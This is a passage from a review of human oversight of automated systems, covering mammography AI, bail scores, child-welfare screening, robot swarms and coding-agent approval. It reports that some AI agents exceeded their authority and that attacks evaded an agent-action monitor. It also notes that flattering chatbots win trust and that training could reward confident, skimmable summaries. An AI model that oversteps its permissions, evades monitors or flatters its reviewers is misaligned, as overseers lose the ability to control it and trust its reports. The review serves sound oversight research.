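Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate stayed the same. This stable rate is reasonable evidence against commission errors, in which radiologists recall women just because the software marked something. Omission errors would appear as missed cancers among low-scoring mammograms. The interval-cancer result limits how common omission errors can have been overall, but it doesn't show how carefully radiologists read a mammogram with a score of 2.

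The trial's 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, and all worked at one reading centre with one AI system and one make of scanner. Less experienced radiologists might do worse when they read alone.

### Germany's larger but weaker study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI system. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use the AI.

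Vara's software tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal and provided a safety net for those that looked highly suspicious. The safety net showed nothing while the radiologist read the images. If the radiologist called a suspicious case normal, an alert showed the worrying area and prompted the radiologist to look again. This is close to the second-reader design, and it keeps the software from influencing the radiologist's first judgement.

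After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted PRAIM's results for which radiologists read each case and whether the software had tagged it as normal, and this made a large difference. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing their software. Some read the tagged cases with the AI and then switched to their old software for the rest, so easy cases were over-represented in the AI group. Before adjustment, the gain in cancer detection was only about 8%, and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). The team's checks, including one with a fake intervention that should have had no effect, support the method. MASAI's results are still more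 trustworthy because it used random assignment, though PRAIM involved many more radiologists and several makes of scanner.

PRAIM is particularly useful for its record of disagreements between radiologists and the software.

| In the AI group | Software tagged as normal, but radiologists were suspicious | Radiologist called normal, but accepted the software's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,032 | 1,077 |
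| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

Radiologists caught cancers that the software had missed, but they recalled 95 women for each one. Recalls prompted by alerts found cancer far more often. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The study doesn't yet show whether they were right, because women usually get no further tests after a radiologist rejects an alert.

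Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that leaving the mammograms tagged as normal unread would have cut the reading by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation accounts for the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged cases in the AI group, but not for any that both they and the software missed. Radiologists might also have read the remaining cases differently if most of the normal ones had been removed.

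MASAI and PRAIM both tested AI as an addition to human reading. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to recall, so neither study shows what would happen without a human reader. In MASAI's interim analysis, leaving mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 7 unread would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed six known cancers. Radiologists also do work that a score can't replace. Among the women whose mammograms had a single reader, radiologists made 114 of the 440 recalls because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

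Another Swedish study came closer to replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, summarises the study's results for more than 58,000 women. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and the AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. But the AI reading was added to the radiologists' own readings, and radiologists discussed suspicious cases before recalling anyone, so the results concern only the first step of screening.

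*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Both changes are in the same direction as in the other studies, but the equipment, staff and women attending may also have changed between the two periods.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

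Screening programmes eventually learn about many of the tumours they miss, because doctors find them later, but courts learn about only one kind of mistake in bail decisions. After an arrest, a US judge may release someone without payment or demand cash bail. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is recorded, but nobody can observe whether someone asked for bail would have stayed out of trouble without it.

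The *selective labels problem* arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. It makes judges and algorithms hard to compare. Suppose a judge releases people with high risk scores only when something else in the case is reassuring. Those people will commit fewer crimes than other high scorers would have if released, so an algorithm tested only on the people the judge released will wrongly look too harsh.

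A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight facts about a person's criminal history. The score estimates the risk that someone will miss a court date or be arrested again, and local rules turn it into a bail recommendation. The judge saw the score in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains what researchers can measure with this design.

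In an invented example, each half of the trial has 1,000 people. U is the unknown number who would commit no crime if released without bail.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 580 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 140 |
| Bail demanded without need | U − 560 | U − 580 |

Nobody knows U, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so subtracting one column from the other removes it. In this example, the score prevents 20 unnecessary bail decisions and causes no extra crime, though the total number of unnecessary decisions remains unknown. The method requires that the score affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, so they must not know whether the judge saw it.

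The trial can't measure the score's accuracy as precisely, because it had no group in which the score alone decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, given the outcomes they could see. The range is narrower when the judge and the score agree more often.

### Judges and the pretrial score

In the 1,891 Dane County cases, seeing the score did not change the judge's error rate. Following the score alone tended to give worse decisions than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen it, mainly because it would have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and violent crime. The researchers tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it also did worse, although models have improved a great deal since 2024.

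The trial therefore found no augmentation, but letting the judge overrule the score was better than following the score every time. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people with AI did worse than a superior AI alone. The trial's result warrants caution because Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data, and their basic error rate counts an unnecessary bail decision as equally bad as a missed crime.

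An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the score had little overall effect, but it may have made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The score seemed to widen the gap between men and women without much effect on racial gaps.

A second trial of the same score took place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from it. The figures below show the share of all cases in which judges disagreed with the recommendation.

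| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge demanded bail, score favoured release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released, score did not favour release | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places, showing the recommendation reduced disagreement by about six cases in 100. The Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the score, while Utah's judges were much harsher. Even when Utah's judges could see that the score favoured release, they demanded bail about 72% of the time. A rule that requires a human decision can therefore leave the software with very little influence.

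In Utah cases where judges saw a recommendation to release, 11.8% of the people they released had an arrest or citation for a new offence within two years, compared with 14.8% of those who had to post bail. These raw figures can't show whether the judges were right to require bail. The judges may have spotted people who were riskier than their scores suggested, or bail may have disrupted people's lives and made crime more likely. Some of the people who had to post bail also spent part of the two years in jail, where they couldn't be arrested for a new crime in the community.

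Imai and colleagues estimate what would have happened if the judge had decided differently by comparing cases that looked alike to the judge. These estimates are more believable in Utah than in most courts because judges there decided from a paper file without a hearing, and the researchers had the same file, including the police officer's written account of the arrest. The estimates still depend on the assumption that nothing else influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour.

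The paper also argues that predicting risk is not enough, because a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone but not whether bail would change that. Two people can have the same high score even if one would commit a crime only if released without bail and the other would do so whatever the judge decides. Bail prevents a crime only in the first case, so a judge who overrides the score for the second person may be right even though the score predicted the risk correctly.

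### Overrides in sentencing and bail records

Court records cover far more decisions than the trials, but researchers using them must handle selective labels differently. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for sentencing. They compared defendants on either side of the scores' cut-offs, and sentences before and after Virginia introduced the scores. These comparisons let them test whether reoffending fell across a whole group without knowing what each prisoner would have done if free.

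Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges often overrode the scores of young defendants. Young people have high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. The overrides made sentences less effective at preventing crime, since some of the riskiest people were locked up for less time. They were not necessarily mistakes, because preventing crime is only one purpose of a sentence.

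*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), examines bail decisions. The study uses courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges receive similar cases. Some judges release many more people than others, and the outcomes for people released by lenient judges help to show what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained.

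About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so their net gain was negative. Most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

This result can be reconciled with the Dane County result, which seems to point the other way. If a recommendation is too harsh in general, a judge can beat it by being more lenient, without any special skill at telling which people are dangerous. Judges also differ a lot, so a result from one county may be weak evidence about another. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

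### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. Since 2016 they have used a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on county records. A higher score means a higher estimated chance that the county will later remove the child from home. Workers can disagree with the score, but they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss some of the highest-scoring reports.

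For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs and show scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. They found that workers had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

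This is some of the best evidence that people can catch a deployed system's errors. The workers were using a real tool, and nobody had told them to look for mistakes. They could check the score against the allegation they had heard and the family's records. But the researchers defined a "wrong" score as one that differed from the correctly calculated score. The workers resisted errors caused by a software fault, which doesn't show that they could spot the cases in which a properly working tool misjudged a child's risk.

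In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county. If the tool had decided alone, the share of reports leading to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limits.

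The 20-point figure is a calculation, because the county never let the tool decide alone. A smaller gap also does not show that children were better off, because that depends on which reports the workers dismissed. The study's findings on accuracy were less clear-cut, partly because of selective labels, meaning that the county may never learn whether a child was in danger if it does not investigate. In the experiment by Green and Chen, by contrast, giving people a risk score sometimes increased racial disparity, so human involvement can change disparities in either direction.

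### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring*, by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), examines a case where overriding the software mostly did harm. Fifteen companies introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, at different times across 130 locations. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

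Managers made an exception whenever they hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Those who made more exceptions had workers who left sooner. They should have had better workers if they were making exceptions because interviews had revealed something the test missed.

Hiring also has a selective labels problem, because a company can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some green applicants whom managers had passed over started work later, which allowed a more direct comparison. They tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the managers had preferred.

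The test was meant to reduce turnover, though managers might reasonably care about other things too, such as reliability or how well someone works. The researchers found no sign that the workers hired as exceptions were more productive. The evidence comes from only one kind of job, and interviews may reveal much more about candidates for senior posts, where the work is less standard and there are fewer past cases on which to base a test.

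### Colonoscopy after AI

All these studies treat people's skill as fixed while they work with the software. Bainbridge argued that it would decline, and a 2025 colonoscopy study is the best-known attempt to measure such a decline in current medical practice. Sánchez ranks colonoscopy alongside mammography as the area with the strongest evidence that AI improves detection, which is a separate question from what happens to doctors when the AI is switched off.

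In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. Doctors then used the software for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

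| Period | AI used | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower after the software was introduced than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software's highlights and searched less carefully without them. That would be a serious problem for any hospital that expects doctors to take over when the software fails.

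The before-and-after design cannot rule out other explanations. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The number of examinations in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, and if the doctors were busier, they may have had less time or been more tired. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without AI over the same months, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

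The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because doctors using the software found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. If AI improves detection, as the randomised trials suggest, we would not expect this result from a change in effort that appears only when the software is off. A change in patients or workload would affect both groups in the second period. A general loss of skill could too, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose their skill.

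The study justifies a better test, but it doesn't establish that AI causes deskilling. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how both groups perform without it. It should also include trainees, who may never develop the skill if they learn with AI. The doctors in the Polish study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the results provide no evidence about people who learn with AI from the start.

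### When overrides helped

People had the best chance of improving on a system when they had relevant information that it lacked. A radiologist can act on a lump that a woman has reported, and a hotline worker hears details of an allegation that aren't in county records. The bail judges who beat the algorithm also seemed to use extra information well. But extra information can also mislead. Hiring managers met the applicants and still chose worse workers, perhaps because interviewing well is a weak predictor of who will stay in the job.

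Correcting a system's error also depends on whether the reviewer can see it. The Allegheny workers could compare a strange score with the family's history, but the radiologists in the laboratory mammogram experiment had only the image to check a false suggestion against, and they often accepted it. The power to override a system is much less useful when the system gives a plausible answer based on information the reviewer can't see.

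Feedback might explain some of the differences between professions, although none of these studies tested this directly. When radiologists recall a woman, further scans and, if needed, a biopsy usually show whether she has cancer. A judge hears when a released person commits a crime, but never learns which detained people would have been harmless if released. Learning from this one-sided feedback could make a judge steadily harsher. Managers, too, see only how long the people they hired stayed, and have little reason to think about those they rejected.

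An override can look like an error when the person and the system have different aims. Virginia's judges wanted to be lenient with the young, which is a recognised aim of sentencing, but the score measured only the risk of reoffending. Hiring managers may have wanted someone they liked, while the company wanted someone who would stay, and a manager's personal preference isn't a good reason to ignore a test. An organisation therefore has to decide which reasons for an override it accepts before it counts how often its staff correct the software.

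## One person supervising many agents or robots

Each system in the field trials gave a person one answer at a time to use, such as a risk score or a bail recommendation. An AI agent or a robot takes one action after another, so its supervisor has to decide when to look as well as what to do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines three ways of overseeing agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it along the way. Someone in charge of several agents has to divide their attention, and the agents they aren't watching may keep working.

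### How many machines one person can handle

Roboticists use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can control at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University described the measure in 2003. A common form of it is

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to get the robot working well again.

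Suppose a search robot works well for 9 minutes after each instruction, and the operator needs 3 minutes to check on it and give it a new one. While it works alone, the operator has time for three other robots, so fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. A fifth robot would add nothing, because the operator would need 15 minutes to get round all five, and each would spend 3 of those minutes waiting.

Later versions of the formula add waiting time to interaction time, including the time before the operator notices that a robot needs help. If waiting adds 1.5 minutes per robot, fan-out falls to 9/4.5 + 1 = 3.

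The same calculation works for coding agents that stop and ask for approval. These figures are invented.

| How the developer reviews | Agent works alone for | Each review takes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each request carefully | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| Glances at each request | 4 minutes | 10 seconds | 25 |
| Reads a finished piece of work | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 |

Fan-out is the number of agents a developer can keep busy, so it rises when the developer reviews less carefully. A company that measures its developers by the number of agents they run will reward those who only glance at each request. Even the careful developer has to answer 60 requests an hour without a break.

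When the concern is safety, neglect time should measure how soon a neglected agent could cause harm, which may be within seconds. A neglected robot often just slows down or stops, but an agent with broad permissions may keep doing the wrong thing.

The time a coding agent works alone varies widely in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

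### Commanding a robot swarm

One person can't instruct a hundred robots individually, so the operator of a robot swarm commands the group, and each robot follows simple rules for reacting to its neighbours. The operator can set a goal, mark an area to search or avoid, steer a few leaders that the rest follow, or change a parameter such as the distance between robots. A command takes about as long to give to 200 robots as to 20, so the fan-out formula no longer applies. The main difficulty is predicting what the group will do.

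In *Human Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people guide simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots searching for information. Participants either selected groups of robots and gave them orders, or placed beacons that influenced nearby robots. Selecting groups generally worked better. In open spaces, simple swarms with no operator did better than those under human control, but operators adapted better where there were obstacles. As with overrides in courts and hospitals, human control was most useful where the machines' own rules did not suit the situation.

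Operators can also do harm by stepping in too early. If a swarm is halfway between two formations, a new order may scatter it, and it would reach the new goal sooner if the operator let it settle first. Researchers call this *neglect benevolence*. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose when to redirect a swarm that was changing shape. Participants learned to get close to the best moment, and did better with a display that made the swarm's internal state easier to see.

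Evidence suggests that both very high and very low workloads cause problems. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a commander in a US military research exercise. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. This shows that one trained person can supervise such a swarm, but not that most people could.

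Too little work causes a different problem, which is distraction. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran four-hour simulations in which one person supervised several unmanned vehicles that needed input only every 10 to 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but kept checking at intervals, and scored 1% below the best. Brief checks at intervals may therefore be enough for some kinds of supervision.

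### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can need a person's attention far more often than those vehicles did. For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably safe.

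In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. It also ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a model checks each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's published counts imply the following results.

| | Person blocked the command | Person approved it | Total |
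|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but unless the company chose the timing at random, part of it could be because people who click quickly get through more requests and so may be over-represented late in a session.

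Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its users, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a system that blocked every command would score 100%.

In real use, many people had already stopped reviewing each action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

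### How developers check an agent's work

Developers who use agents every day describe much supervision that approval counts miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Much of the supervision came before the agent started. Developers set limits, such as lists of things the agent must never delete, then agreed on a plan with it and split the job into small pieces.

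They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Small tasks finished quickly, so a glance or a check at the end seemed enough. Some had found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, and one of them would stop it and start again with new instructions. They did most of their checking afterwards, on large amounts of code they hadn't written. After each correction, they had to check the code again, because the agent might have changed something else.

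To cope, developers used shortcuts. They treated a good plan as evidence of good work, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the agent's summary of its work. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same errors.

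These shortcuts make sense for a prototype but are dangerous for a payment system. The developers knew this, and one who worked on code that other teams relied on said, "I read every single line." Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors got through, so the interviews can't show which shortcuts are safe. Their participants were also skilled and well-resourced, and mostly gave agents small jobs.

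### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about automation to agents, warning that a developer who spends the day approving an agent's work gets less practice at the reasoning needed to judge that work, and that a newcomer may never learn to reason that way.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies can use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would be harder to review carefully, which would make the approvals even less reliable.

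The paper is a statement of position and has no new experiment. The measurements it cites support parts of the argument:

- The Polish colonoscopy study found lower detection when doctors worked without AI after its introduction.
- Initial research on essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model.
- People preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them more than they did less flattering ones.
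- The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rely on shortcuts.

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and much of it measures something other than catching errors. The paper describes no study that followed people through months of supervising agents to see whether they caught fewer mistakes. The feedback loop is also a prediction. Anthropic's experiment measured a fall in detection within one session, which could be tiredness that a break would cure. A test of the stronger claim would measure how well developers find planted errors before and after several months of working with agents, and compare them with similar developers who kept writing code themselves.

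Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users only have to judge a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Both concerns are reasonable, but researchers can use usage records to partly check whether people are failing to adapt.

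### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users do supervise differently. In the data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work.)

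Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still supervise their agents, but in a different way. People who approve each step seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run can save their attention for when something goes wrong. The vehicle operator who checked back at intervals shows that this strategy can work.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise is 4 interruptions per 100 turns, and it doesn't show that people interrupted at the right time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the main categories. People who stay for 750 sessions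 may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

There is better evidence that steering helps an agent finish its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person in the loop performed better than fully autonomous ones. A user knows what they want and can supply facts the agent lacks, which is a different skill from spotting a dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones.

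The agent can also decide when to involve the person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking for clarification is a form of deferral, so it doesn't catch errors the agent is confident about. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their authority, so a supervisor who relies on interrupting also needs limits that the agent cannot ignore.

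### Designs that ask for fewer approvals

Developers and researchers now offer several alternatives to approving every action.

| Design | How it works | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by risk tier | Rules block some actions, allow others and send the rest to a person | Controlled test of rules that users set themselves |
| Automated screening | A model checks actions first and blocks or refers risky ones | Controlled tests, mostly by a company selling it |
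| Plan approval | A person approves the whole plan before work starts | Usage data and interviews |
| Batch review | A person reviews a finished piece of work as a whole | Interviews about similar practices |
| Reversible actions | The agent works on drafts or copies, so a person can undo mistakes | Mainly an argument from design |
| Seeded test errors | The organisation plants known errors and checks who catches them | Use in airport baggage screening |
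| Reviewer rotation | People change tasks or take turns | Research on attention in other jobs |

*Approval by risk tier* usually depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules first block actions that are always forbidden, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. An agent might be allowed to tidy a draft, required to ask before emailing a customer, and barred from deleting the customer database. The person sees fewer requests, but a mistake in the rules can let a dangerous action through without anyone seeing it.

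Grading actions one at a time can also miss steps that are acceptable alone but not together. For example, a company may let an agent read customer records and email suppliers, but not want it to email those records to a supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

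Letting users write the rules may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 AI agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and others set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

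The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

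People who approved every action in Yan's simulation blocked roughly 60% of unwanted actions, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that people find it harder to stay alert for rare events. Over a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were unwanted, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Automated review also did slightly worse than people in Yan's study, so the large gap Anthropic found between the two may not hold for other tools or other kinds of mistake.

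Automated screening can help people catch rare errors by filtering out most of the safe actions before review. In an invented example, 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A screening model flags 9 of them, along with about 100 safe actions (1%), and the tenth dangerous action goes ahead without review. A person then reviews about 109 actions, of which 1 in 12 is dangerous, instead of 10,000, of which 1 in 1,000 is. If they catch 7 of the 9, they do far better than Anthropic's testers, who would catch 1 or 2 at their measured rate.

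Auto mode instead blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Outside testers from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped find attacks it missed. After changes, its miss rate on their artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

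*Plan approval* replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and asks again before its code is added to the shared project. People rejected 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they engage with them, although many may have disliked the approach without seeing any danger in it. The agent may also depart from the plan, so it is risky to treat the plan as a record of the work. Software could compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent when they differ.

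*Batch review* lets a person judge related changes together, but only after the agent has made them, so it is safest for *reversible actions*. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and deletion to a recycle bin where the task allows. A person can then catch a mistake an hour later and still prevent the harm. This doesn't work for a payment or a message to a customer, so a person needs to decide on those actions beforehand.

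*Seeded test errors* would show an organisation whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays for this purpose, and Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test error could trigger a break, retraining or a change of task. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

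*Reviewer rotation* is meant to prevent fatigue and maintain skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. The second option costs more because a person has to do work that an agent could have done. An organisation could seed errors in the agents' work and check whether people who still do the task themselves catch more of them, which could help it decide whether the extra cost is worthwhile.

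## Inquiries, laws and surveys

Usage records show how often supervisors approve or interrupt, but rarely how a missed error affected people. Official inquiries can reconstruct that, along with what the responsible person could see, how much time they had and what they were allowed to do. Human oversight failed in different ways in three well-documented cases. Australia's government had removed people from the process, Dutch officials acted on warnings they couldn't examine, and a safety driver in Arizona was looking at her phone.

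### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, a summary by the Australian Public Service Commission. Software compared fortnightly records from the welfare agency, Centrelink, with annual income figures from the tax office. It often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

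Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when they truthfully reported no income, and could bill them for benefits they were entitled to.

A compliance officer would have had a good chance of noticing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) says that officers used to take part in every investigation. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted recipients and could require employers to provide payment details. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that, under the automated scheme, the department wanted to make as many interventions in a week as it usually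 made in a year.

In the main online phase, no official checked the debts before they went out. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the official inquiry's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them. Debts were reviewed only if the recipient appealed, and the recipient had to find the error, obtain the evidence and prove the department wrong. In The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), the acting ombudsman describes how complex fact-finding had shifted from the department to the individual. Disproving a debt could require payslips from as far back as 2010–11.

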